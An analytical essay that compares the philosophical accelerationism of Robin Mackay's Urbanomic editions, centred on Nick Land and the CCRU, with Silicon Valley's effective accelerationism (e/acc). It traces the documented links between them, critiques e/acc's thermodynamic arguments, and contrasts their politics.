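# How the accelerationism of Robin Mackay's editions differs from effective accelerationism (e/acc)

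## The two accelerationisms, their texts and the documented links between them

Accelerationism is the view that people should intensify capitalism's technological and social changes rather than resist them, in order to get beyond present-day capitalism or reach what it is producing. Two bodies of writing go by the name. The older is philosophical and draws on French theory of the 1970s and on a group of British academics and artists of the 1990s. Most of its readers know it through books that Robin Mackay edited or published. The newer, effective accelerationism or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter in 2022 among people who work in technology. Its supporters urge the fastest possible development of technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), through free markets.

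The accelerationism of Robin Mackay's editions shares a name with effective accelerationism (e/acc), but only a few brief documents connect them, nearly all through the British philosopher Nick Land. Land wrote much of what Mackay published, though some of the other contributors want a politics he rejects.

### The Mackay editions

Mackay directs Urbanomic, a British publisher and arts organisation. In 2011 he and the philosopher Ray Brassier published *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings from 1987 to 2007. Land had taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where in 1995 he and the theorist Sadie Plant started the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which combined philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. The book opens with essays on Kant, Heidegger, Nietzsche and Georges Bataille. By the end, according to the publisher's description, Land is blending poetics,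 cryptography and the occult into texts that fit no recognisable genre.

The most relevant pieces for a comparison with e/acc are in the middle of the book. In "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", all from the 1990s, Land treats capitalism as a runaway process that is assembling machine intelligence. He read "Meltdown" aloud at a Warwick conference in the spring of 1994, according to *The New Yorker*'s *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (February 2026).

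Mackay edited his next book, *#Accelerate* (2014), with the philosopher Armen Avanessian. It arranges twenty-six pieces in four parts. "Anticipations" starts with Karl Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and goes on to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagined machines evolving, the Russian cosmist Nikolai Fyodorov and the economist Thorstein Veblen. "Ferment" is largely French and largely from the 1970s, with texts by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard, Jacques Camatte and Gilles Lipovetsky, but it also includes the feminist Shulamith Firestone and the novelist J. G. Ballard. "Cyberculture" covers Warwick, with texts by Land, Plant and Iain Hamilton Grant and two by the CCRU. The last part, "Acceleration", is the longest, with eleven pieces. The best known is the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who want to redirect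 technology built under capitalism towards a planned, post-capitalist society. This part also includes Reza Negarestani's "The Labour of the Inhuman", Brassier's "Prometheanism and its Critics" and "Teleoplexy", a later essay by Land, whose name is on three of the book's twenty-six pieces.

The philosopher David Cunningham, in *A Marxist Heresy*, read the book as an intellectual prehistory for the Srnicek and Williams manifesto. The order of the contents gives this reading some support, since the book starts with Marx and leads to a left-wing programme. But the programme is followed by a text from Land, who thinks it hopeless.

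Urbanomic also issued the CCRU's collective texts, as *Writings 1997–2003* (2017). An essay that Urbanomic published dates the unit's expulsion from Warwick to 1997, so the volume mostly records what the members did afterwards. The same essay finds an early, unformed accelerationism in older pieces: Plant and Land's "Cyberpositive", and Land's "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire", "Meltdown" and "CyberGothic". Those are in the other two books.

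The word "accelerationism", in its current sense, comes from the British critic Benjamin Noys, who introduced it as a criticism more than a decade after "Meltdown". In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) says that he coined the word and describes himself as a critic of what it names. *The New Yorker* dates the coinage to 2008, while Shaviro, in *No Speed Limit*, cites Noys's work of 2010.

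Mackay and Avanessian kept some of the complaint in their own definition. They call accelerationism "a political heresy", the claim that the only radical response to capitalism is to speed up its uprooting and alienating tendencies. In Urbanomic's *Introduction* to the volume, they place it uneasily "between subversion and acquiescence". Their definition starts from capitalism as a problem that calls for a response, while e/acc does not.

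The best evidence of how far the collection speaks for its editor is Jiménez de Cisneros's e-mail interview with Mackay from the summer of 2014, in *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*. Mackay said that "there are many 'accelerationisms'" and that this was the main reason for publishing the book. He wanted to trace how each new version took up some features of its forerunners and dropped others, and then to ask whether the position could be made coherent now. He was not trying to present a unified movement "and to demand their adherence to it".

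Jiménez de Cisneros also asked about neoreaction, the anti-democratic online movement linked with the blogger Curtis Yarvin and with Land's essay "The Dark Enlightenment". Mackay replied that none of this material "appears explicitly" in *#Accelerate*. The word "explicitly" is a fair and necessary qualification, because Land was already a prominent neoreactionary when "Teleoplexy" came out. In the same interview Mackay urged readers to take neoreactionary ideas seriously "even if they viscerally disgust you", which falls short of endorsing them. He thought left accelerationism faced a "very, very difficult task" in finding anything other than consumer capitalism to drive progress, but he still hoped accelerationism would turn out to be more than a thought experiment. His remarks show both interest and doubt, and they don't establish that he held the views in any of the books.

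### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records some of the reaction, much of it from people asking what e/acc was. Jezos described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and later admitted the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded and staffed research on AI risks.

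Weeks later, on 10 July 2022, Jezos and a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Its short points begin with the thermodynamics of living matter and end with a case for free markets and against regulating AI. The pair described the document as "quickly put together point-form notes" and referred readers to an earlier post by another account, Swarthy.

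E/acc attracted interest from people with money and followers, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their profiles. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, brought similar ideas to a much larger public, mostly in sentences that start with "We believe". It does not use the term "effective accelerationism". Andreessen wrote as an ally, so his text is evidence of the ideas around e/acc more than of its founders' doctrine.

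At the start of December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from later that month, Verdon said that reporters had matched recordings of his voice and gone through securities filings. He said he had started the account to try out ideas he felt unable to express under his own name. He wrote the manifesto with Bayeslord at about the time he founded his company, Extropic, which designs AI hardware that uses thermodynamic fluctuations to compute. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that Extropic had raised $14.1 million by then. It is unclear whether the hardware has since lived up to the announcement.

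The state of the movement in late 2026 is also hard to measure, since anyone can join by editing a profile. Verdon has called it a framework that others can "fork", as programmers do when they copy a project and develop it differently, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin soon did so with a variant called d/acc. Some indirect evidence comes from Noys, who surveyed what was left of accelerationism in November 2025 and found hardly anyone on the left still claiming the word. He found it still in use among far-right terrorists, who use it to mean deliberately provoking social conflict, and in e/acc, which he placed in "the upper levels of the corporate world".

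### The paper trail

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that capitalism is "a form of intelligence", because it keeps rearranging civilisation to capture useful energy. They add in a footnote near the end that this view "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize" in what they call "his original founding text for accelerationism".

The word "also" acknowledges a parallel, whereas a writer who had taken the idea from Land would more naturally have said so. The idea was available elsewhere, too. Andreessen calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and then turns to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The phrase "founding text" is also odd, because Land's essays of the 1990s came to be seen as founding accelerationism only after Noys had supplied the word.

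E/acc's one reference to Land is a footnote that links to a web page. Turing Church noted in December 2023 that the linked text is reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*, but did not give its title. It could be "Machinic Desire", where Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, or "Meltdown", where markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". Both fit about equally well. The title matters less to Mackay's role than it might seem, because a reader could follow the link without learning that Urbanomic exists.

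The body of the *Notes* contains better evidence of borrowing, though it credits no one. Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc aims to hasten the limit of the whole adaptive process, which they say is often called "the technocapital singularity". Land's "Meltdown" opens with the statement that "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Two people do not arrive at that phrase independently. But Jezos and Bayeslord may not have taken it from the essay, since "often" implies that the phrase was already in use, and Land's work had long been circulating online. The New Atlantis describes technology workers who, disillusioned after 2016, turned to Land and to Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of Curtis Yarvin. That is a plausible route from Warwick to Silicon Valley, and it runs through neoreaction, the one part of Land's work that Mackay said was not explicitly in the Reader.

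Andreessen acknowledges his debt to Land more openly. He writes that combining technology and markets produces "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". He describes it as an engine of perpetual growth and abundance that "works for us", which is close to the reverse of what Land expects from it. When he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", he leaves Land out and bases his case for it on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances.

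Land appears again at the end of the manifesto, in a list of fifty-six "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" that Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters. The list includes Adam Smith, Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman, along with John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Land is the only contributor to *#Accelerate* on it. Marx, Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard, Plant, Srnicek, Williams and Negarestani are all missing. The list does include Friedrich Nietzsche and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism. Noys traces the older accelerationism's tone to Nietzsche and compares its course to Futurism's, so on these points the two movements may resemble each other because they share ancestors.

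The prose of both documents has the same gap. Neither the *Notes* nor the manifesto mentions left accelerationism, even to reject it. Andreessen names communism and central planning among his enemies, but he shows no awareness that some self-described accelerationists had wanted to plan an economy. Both texts also omit Mackay, Urbanomic and the idea of accelerationism as a heresy about capitalism. A reader who learned the word from these two texts would think that only market enthusiasts had ever used it.

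When Verdon explained to Fridman how he had come to e/acc, he talked about out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics and the physicist Jeremy England, and did not mention Land. But in the same explanation he called pessimism about the future "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely. Hyperstition is the CCRU's word for fictions that make themselves real. Hsu's later interview with him, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, includes a segment of nearly twenty minutes titled "Hyperstition vs AI Doom". Verdon's e/acc did inherit at least some vocabulary from the CCRU, but this is weak evidence that he had read the books, because the word had long since spread beyond them and an extremely online physicist could easily have picked it up from other people's posts.

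Reports of Land's standing in Silicon Valley have multiplied since, but they may not reflect his standing in 2022. In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". When the magazine *Compact* asked Land about this roughly a week later, he said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone there. He also thought the question reversed cause and effect, since on his theory the ideas come from the future and the industry was never waiting for him to supply them. Someone who believes this has little reason to keep track of his own influence, so Land's ignorance of it is weak evidence against it. The same month, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from Andreessen's own firm, included the question "Who Is Nick Land?", which suggests that the venture capitalists still felt he needed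 an introduction two years after Andreessen had listed him as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism.

Within months, Land was meeting people from the AI industry in person. *The New Yorker* describes a party for about a hundred people that David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, hosted at a San Francisco mansion. Richard Craib, whose hedge fund Numerai trades by AI, had flown Land in from Shanghai for his first public appearance in the United States since 2016, and Land had spent the week meeting people in technology. After an awkward conversation on stage with Yarvin, Land moved to a fire pit outside. Young people, many of whom said they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney, followed him and asked what would happen next. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* confirms that the party took place and that a crowd gathered around him.

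The scene is good evidence that people who build AI systems admired Land in early 2026, but it reveals very little about where e/acc came from. The magazine's sources said a growing number of reading groups were taking up his work, which could as easily be a result of e/acc and Andreessen's manifesto as a cause of them. The documented links between Land and the movement's founding are still just a footnote, a few borrowed terms and, a year later, an entry in an alphabetical list.

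People on the older side have had their say about the newcomers, and not all of it is warm. 

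## How each side argues from energy and markets to intelligence

Land and the e/acc founders, Jezos and Bayeslord, all regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land starts from feedback, in which the output of a process returns to it as input, while the e/acc founders start from the physics of heat.

### Land's runaway loop

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land begins with devices such as the thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it gets too warm, keeping the temperature roughly steady. This is negative feedback, a loop that corrects change. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound climbs to a howl. Land matches negative feedback with what Deleuze and Guattari call territorialization, which holds social life in fixed forms, and positive feedback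 with deterritorialization, which loosens those forms. He writes that deterritorialization is "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

Deleuze and Guattari were less single-minded than Land. In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, Tuomas (2022) accepts that their terms match the two kinds of feedback, but points out that by 1980 they were warning that deterritorialization can do harm, and that Land dismissed the warning.

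Land draws his example of positive feedback from economic history, where commerce and industry stimulate each other. A mill that sells more cloth can buy better looms, which make the cloth cheaper and bring in more buyers. In "Teleoplexy", from Mackay and Avanessian's Reader, he adds the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea that production grows through indirect methods, such as making tools first. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but far more afterwards. Savings are turned into equipment, which raises output and leaves more to save. Land sees technology and the economy as so nearly one thing that he combines the two words into "techonomic".

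As the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself. People make tools for their own purposes, but in the loop the purpose of tools becomes making more tools. Land coined "teleoplexy" for this turning of means into ends. He describes it as a magnitude, like temperature, and as "indistinguishable from intelligence". His reasoning starts from prices, which already combine what millions of people know about scarcity and demand and direct money accordingly. He argues that a price system that could calculate its own value would direct capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement, and then into an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines.

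Nobody directs this process. In "Machinic Desire" Land writes that the intelligence must "assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", the enemy being human society. He supports this with the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life, which suggests that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, which shaped the components of DNA and were then replaced by it. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's remark that another such change is under way. On this account, people are helping to form the intelligence that will replace them, as the clay helped to form DNA.

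In "Circuitries", Land quotes a writer on cybernetics who says that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in. Land replies that this is true only of short-range runaway loops, which grow until they break, while long-range ones redesign themselves as they go. The history of industry gives him some support, since capitalism has outlived the steam engine and many other technologies that once defined it. But he offers no way to tell beforehand which kind of loop one is in, and Tuomas, who cites the climate crisis against him, evidently doubts that capitalism is the long-range kind.

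In "Teleoplexy", Land is more open to being wrong than his tone suggests. He admits that prices are a poor guide to what he wants to measure, that a state or a company might abort the process, and that research could disconfirm his expectation. He takes back much of this in the 2017 essay, where he maintains that anything which consistently feeds acceleration must "by essence, be capital". A planned economy that outpaced every market would then count as capital too, which protects the theory from counterexamples but means it predicts rather little.

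This is Land's argument, and not every writer in the Mackay editions shares it. Jacques Camatte also thought that capital had escaped human will, but as Mackay and Avanessian explain in their introduction, he concluded that people should reject production altogether and "leave this world".

### Entropy, Bataille and the death drive

Land describes the loop using terms from the physics of heat. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless, while free energy is the part that can still do work. In *Meltdown*, Land calls modernity a "hot culture", meaning one that is inventive and prone to social dissolution. In "Circuitries", his short list of long-range runaways includes the chemist Ilya Prigogine's "dissipative structures", which are patterns that last only while energy flows through them, such as the rolling cells in a pan of heated oil. The list also includes Nietzsche's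 will to power and Freud's death drive, so it is not physics.

Land took from Bataille the idea that the sun gives away more energy than living things can use, so life grows until it runs out of room and must then squander the surplus. Wark's *On Nick Land* (2017) treats this solar economy as one of two keys to Land's early work, in which everything moves towards heat death, the final state where no free energy remains. Jezos and Bayeslord also describe life as a means of using up energy, but they do not mention Bataille, and the resemblance is limited because he was fascinated by waste while they care about growth. If he influenced them at all, it was probably through Land.

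Freud thought the nervous system works to get rid of stimulation, like a thermostat set to zero. Later he proposed that living things also have a drive to return to an inorganic state. In "Machinic Desire", Land instead gives the thermostat's role to Eros, which preserves the organism, and uses "death" to name the positive feedback that leaves the organism behind. On Wark's reading, capital itself is the death drive, and it accelerates extinction.

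This argument contains no measurements or equations. "Teleoplexy" lists free energy dissipation among many things that are supposed to rise together, including efficiency and intelligence. Without the references to entropy, the argument for the loop would still rest on cybernetics and economics, whatever its merits, while e/acc's argument depends more on its physics.

### The e/acc argument from heat

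In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord begin with dissipative adaptation, Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source can drift towards arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated energy well. They take this to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Life is such matter, and they think it replicates because more copies use up free energy faster. They treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence has a similar effect on a shorter timescale, because a creature that can recognise patterns finds resources without waiting for its species to evolve.

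Jezos and Bayeslord then extend the argument to groups. Companies and states, in their account, are "meta-organisms", wholes made of many agents, and they compete for resources under capitalism. Resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation, itself a larger organism. Jezos and Bayeslord call capitalism intelligent because it sorts resources in this way. Therefore, e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards bigger and smarter civilisations.

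Jezos and Bayeslord start by saying that matter converts free energy into entropy, but when they reach the will of the universe, they say that civilisations convert it into "utility". Entropy is not the same as utility, since a fire produces entropy whether or not anyone needs the heat.

### What the physics supports

Jezos and Bayeslord derive the "exponentially" from a result that they call the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem. The physicist Gavin Crooks published his relation in 1999, and its simplest form compares a change with the same change run backwards:

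P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the forward change releases, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Suppose that going from state A to state B releases 10 kT. The ratio is then e to the power of 10, so a system that starts in A is about 22,000 times as likely to reach B in a given time as a system that starts in B is to reach A. Everyday processes release far more heat, which makes the ratio so large that a billiard ball stopped by friction does not start rolling again.

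Crooks's relation compares each change only with its reverse, so it does not compare B with a third state. If A can also turn into C, releasing only 2 kT, then within an hour the system could have a 50% chance of reaching C and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching B. The relation allows this because it requires only that the return from C be about 7 times rarer than the change from A to C, and the return from B 22,000 times rarer than the change from A to B. So the most dissipative future need not be the likely one. Given unlimited time and no outside energy supply, the system would spend most of its time in B, but that is thermal equilibrium, where nothing is alive.

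England is more careful in his claims than e/acc is in using them. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (published in a journal in 2013), England (2012) derived the minimum heat that a self-copying system must give off. This minimum is higher for systems that grow faster and last longer. He estimated it at 7 kilocalories per mole for one self-copying RNA molecule, compared with roughly 10 in experiments. DNA is far more durable, so it would have to give off at least 16 in the same reaction, which is more than the reaction supplies. He also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times its minimum, which he considered remarkably efficient. His admiration for low heat output is hard to reconcile with the e/acc claim that producing entropy faster is "more optimal".

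Even the minimum is now disputed. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) used the same theoretical framework and concluded that England's formula cannot connect growth and decay rates to heat as people assume. The formula treats decay as growth in reverse, with the replicator turning back into its own ingredients. Kolchinsky showed that if growth and this kind of decay both kept to a fixed rate per individual, the heat per copy would have to increase without limit as the population grew. Real replicators mostly break down into waste products instead, so their growth and decay are separate processes, with no universal law relating them.

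E/acc's argument needs the later hypothesis. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a paper from England's group, deals with many particles under a changing outside force and does not assume that anything copies itself. It argues that highly ordered, stable structures that form far from equilibrium must have absorbed and dissipated a reliably high amount of work while forming. In 2015 England presented the idea as "dissipative adaptation" in matter that assembles itself under an outside drive. The hypothesis lets us infer something about an ordered structure's history, but it does not imply that whatever dissipates most will be ordered, let alone intelligent.

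Later work has given the hypothesis some support. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) tested it in theory on a simple quantum system with three energy levels, and found that the best-adapted state was the one that absorbed the most work and then gave off the most heat. This is encouraging for England's hypothesis, though the system is far simpler than a market. E/acc's supporters can also cite *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review which concludes from England's work that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation, even without natural selection. Jezos and Bayeslord's reading therefore has a basis in the scientific literature, but they dropped the conditions attached to it.

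*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, goes through those conditions. It finds no mistake in England's derivation, but dissipation is only one of four factors in his equation that decide which of two outcomes is more likely. The others are how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system can move between the states, and how consistent the dissipation is from path to path. The outcome with more dissipation is more likely when the other three factors are equal, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

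The post's examples are more convincing than its algebra. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil, so dissipation gives no reason to expect the tree. Mercury is lifeless, yet it takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth, because it is much nearer the sun, though much smaller. An e/acc supporter could answer that a technological civilisation does more than intercept sunlight. It splits uranium that would otherwise have stayed in the ground far longer, and Jezos and Bayeslord want it to look for free energy beyond the solar system. That is a fair reply about Earth, but black holes hold vastly more entropy than stars or anything living. By the post's estimate, dropping bacterial food into a black hole would produce more entropy than letting bacteria breed on that food for any number of generations. A goal of maximising entropy would therefore favour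 black holes over life. Maximising useful work would be a more attractive goal for e/acc, but England's equations don't support it.

Classical thermodynamics determines which way a change can go, but not how fast it happens. It favours diamond turning into graphite at room temperature, for example, but the change is too slow to notice. The rate depends on the barriers to the change, which are the subject of kinetics. E/acc's best reply is that people can therefore act as catalysts, since there would be nothing to accelerate if physics fixed the pace of technology. That may be right, but then the case for going faster has to rest on something other than thermodynamics.

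### Variance and central control

E/acc turns from physics to biology to argue against central control. Jezos and Bayeslord cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as the rule that a population's average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies. If two equally common types grow at rates 1 and 3, the average is 2 and each type is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. The faster type gains share, and the average rises at a rate of 1. If the types grow at 1.9 and 2.1 instead, the average is still 2, but the variance is 0.01, so the average rises a hundred times more slowly. On this argument, a planner who makes everyone alike nearly halts adaptation.

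The arithmetic is right if the types breed true and their growth rates stay the same as the mix changes, conditions that Jezos and Bayeslord leave out. Fisher's theorem counts only the heritable part of the variance, and only the change that comes directly from selection in a constant environment. Companies, however, copy their rivals and change their business, and how fast one grows depends on who else is in the market. Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. In the example with rates 1 and 3, after two units of time the faster type makes up 98 per cent of the population and the variance has fallen to about 0.07. Competition therefore needs a steady supply of newcomers, and a dominant firm can cut off that supply just as a ministry can.

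Fitness is also not the same as welfare. If the type growing at rate 3 is a company that sells an addictive drug, the average rises exactly as before.

E/acc has a reply that requires no theorem. Selection needs some variety to work on, and Jezos and Bayeslord argue separately that planners use oversimplified models and that information loses detail as it moves up a hierarchy. This is a respectable argument, and Hayek had made much of the same argument long before them. It is also where they come closest to Land, who doesn't need entropy to make it either and was already mocking "the last dreams of top-down prediction and control" in "Meltdown".

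### From "is" to "ought"

Some critics object that even if the universe did favour growing civilisations, people would have no obligation to help. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* similarly argues that infant death is common in nature, yet people have never felt bound to go along with it. It adds that if people can choose whether to help, the universe's preference can't be very strong, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity.

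Jezos and Bayeslord partly answer this with the condition "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". On this reading, people who already want more intelligence can use physics to choose which tendencies to work with, as a sailor heading east uses a west wind, but physics doesn't supply the goal. This repairs the logic, but e/acc can then no longer appeal to the universe to justify its goal, and someone who wants something else has no reason to follow. Jezos and Bayeslord also suggest that more intelligent organisations will win out anyway, but that is a forecast about who survives, which could include the cancer.

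Land is open to the same objection, since he also tells people what to do. The point of analysing capitalism, he writes, "is to do more of it". In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that the only agency left to people is to cooperate with the process, which sounds much like following the will of the universe. But he does not promise that the process is good for anyone. In the 2017 essay he calls the loop "inherently nihilistic" because it appeals to nothing beyond itself: "It grows in order to grow." He comes closest to praise in "Teleoplexy", where the market selects for an "absolute but obscure improvement" in the machinery.

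When Sobchak asked what accelerationism could teach about the present, Land said that acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He was talking about institutions that fall apart faster than anyone can follow, so he was using entropy as a metaphor, as he usually does. Jezos and Bayeslord use the term literally, and they look at the same growth and see civilisation getting larger, smarter and better.

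## What each side wants from capitalism, the state and political action

Land and the e/acc founders disagree about whether people need to help capitalism. Srnicek and Williams want to free technology from the market altogether. Unconditional accelerationists don't expect any political programme, left or right, to make a difference.

| Programme | What to accelerate | What is in the way | Who acts |
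|---|---|---|---|
| Left accelerationism | Technology, beyond what capitalism has a use for | Capitalism, and a left that has given up on the future | An organised left, with economic planners |
| Land | Capital, which for him is the same thing as acceleration | Human politics in general, later progressive institutions in particular | Capital; people can cooperate or leave |
| Unconditional accelerationism | The process is already accelerating | Nothing that politics could remove | Nobody |
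| E/acc | Technology and markets, above all AI | Regulation, central control and pessimism | Founders, engineers and investors |

### Left accelerationism and the plan

In the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Srnicek and Williams argue that capitalism holds technology back. Companies fight over patents and monopolise ideas, and people who once expected space travel get "marginally better consumer gadgetry". In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but work has instead spread into the rest of life. Srnicek and Williams want to repurpose capitalism's networks of production, finance and logistics rather than smash the system. For example, software that a retailer uses to predict demand might help a public agency decide what to make.

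Mackay thought repurposing capitalist technology was harder than people appreciate. He told Jiménez de Cisneros that each technology needs its own analysis to determine how deeply capitalist relations are built into it. A public agency could probably still use demand forecasting, for example, but it might have no use for a system that targets advertisements.

The repurposed economy would need a plan. Srnicek and Williams admire Project Cybersyn, in which Chile's socialist government tried to manage industry through a computer network in the early 1970s, and they mention similar Soviet experiments. They admit that these failed and blame the political and technological limits of the time. This explanation conveniently avoids blaming planning itself, but the computers were weak and a military coup did end Cybersyn. They also want to combine "The Plan" with "The Network", meaning central direction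 with improvised local order. They define democracy more by its goal, which they call collective self-mastery, than by voting or assemblies, and they defend some secrecy and hierarchy. They leave unclear what should happen when a majority dislikes the plan.

Srnicek and Williams disagree with Land about direction. They write that he "confuses speed with acceleration", because capitalism moves fast only within fixed limits, whereas real acceleration is "navigational". Cunningham objects that speeding up and steering are different, and that the important word in the manifesto is really "repurposing". Srnicek and Williams are correct about the physics, since a car that turns at constant speed is accelerating. Cunningham's political point still holds, though, because whatever the speed, someone who mainly wants to change who owns the machines and what they are for is a fairly traditional socialist.

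### Land's reply, and his exit

Land replied in 2017 that Srnicek and Williams could separate left from right only by drawing a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He sees capital as the runaway loop and nothing else. Wages, shareholders and consumer goods are, in his view, accidents that capital will eventually shed, so there is no technology for the left to rescue from it. He makes this true by definition, as the previous section explained. He called their programme "a new Leninism without the NEP", referring to the New Economic Policy, which let private trade back into Soviet Russia in 1921. The jibe has some basis, because the manifesto approvingly quotes Lenin on planned state organisation, but Land ignores what Srnicek and Williams wrote about the network.

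Land's politics changed less than his vocabulary. In the 1990s he wanted to free capitalism from what he called the "human security system", and he and the CCRU expected the early internet to dissolve individual identity. Instead, it led to Facebook, which is built around personal profiles. By the 2010s, as Compact recounts, Land blamed almost entirely the progressive left for obstructing capitalism. He used Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities, media and officials who, in his view, decide what people may think.

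This neoreactionary work lies outside the Mackay editions, at least explicitly. In his blog posts of the 2010s, Land showed no interest in winning elections. He and other neoreactionaries borrowed the political scientist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice", meaning taking part in politics, and "exit", meaning leaving. They chose exit, to floating colonies, privately governed cities or, in Land's case, Shanghai. He wrote in 2013 that "Our cause is depoliticization". The whole programme was harsher than that phrase suggests. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that Land has advocated eugenics and what he terms "hyper-racism".

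Unconditional accelerationism accepts Land's view of the process but not his wish to remove obstacles to it. Land welcomed its young proponents in 2017 and thought they were now carrying accelerationism forward. One of them, Mattie Colquhoun, later described trying to add "a kind of Stoic subject", presumably a person who focuses on their own conduct because they can't control events. By Colquhoun's account, most readers rejected this as too humanist.

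### E/acc's case for markets

Jezos and Bayeslord state their politics briefly in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They want the free market to determine the uses of new technologies, and they accuse those who would restrain them of "fear-mongering". They oppose over-regulation in general and name the factions of effective altruism that are against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at all kinds of tasks. Besides the case against planners described earlier, they argue that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt, since everything below depends on them.

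The e/acc founders think planners' models would be too simple even under total surveillance, because people have to be able to understand the models. This argument rules out Cybersyn, even with better sensors. But it is about human planners, and e/acc expects machines to outgrow human understanding. If they do, a left accelerationist can ask why such a machine couldn't plan the economy. The founders would have to answer with Hayek's argument that much economic knowledge is local and never reaches a central planner, or with their worry about corruption, which gets worse if a single machine runs the economy.

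In a footnote to the *Notes*, Jezos and Bayeslord favor the "network states" proposed by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. These are online communities that acquire territory and make their own rules. Many such states would compete for members and capital until several workable models of government emerged. The idea resembles neoreactionary exit, though Jezos and Bayeslord do not attack democracy. Its weaknesses are that people must be able to afford to leave and that a badly built AI in one network state could harm the residents of all the others.

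Andreessen has a more conventional view of the state. He wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, praises liberal democracies, and expects markets to pay for research and welfare programmes. Besides central planning, his enemies include monopolies, cartels and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He thinks any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He rejects a universal basic income because he says it would turn people into "zoo animals". Srnicek and Williams start from the wish to work less, while Andreessen promises that job growth can continue forever.

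As for who should steer this, Verdon told Fridman in December 2023 that he was "for billionaires". According to Fortune (2023), he compared their power to "proof-of-stake voting", a cryptocurrency method that gives people who hold more coins more say in confirming transactions. The comparison is too favorable to billionaires, because in many such systems a participant who cheats forfeits the coins, whereas an investor can profit from a technology that harms other people.

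### Mackay's question about the motor

In 2014 Mackay thought the left had the harder case to make. He told Jiménez de Cisneros that it had to find "some motor other than" the incentives of consumer capitalism, or its case would look like wishful thinking next to Land's "hard-ass reckless realism". He thought the open-source movement, whose programmers often write software without pay, might be one.

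E/acc implies that nobody needs to look for a driving force other than capitalism. Andreessen, borrowing from the economist David Friedman, argues that people do things for others out of love, for money or because someone forces them. He says that "love doesn't scale" and that force has failed, which leaves money. This is a serious answer to anyone who hopes to run an economy on the spirit of open source.

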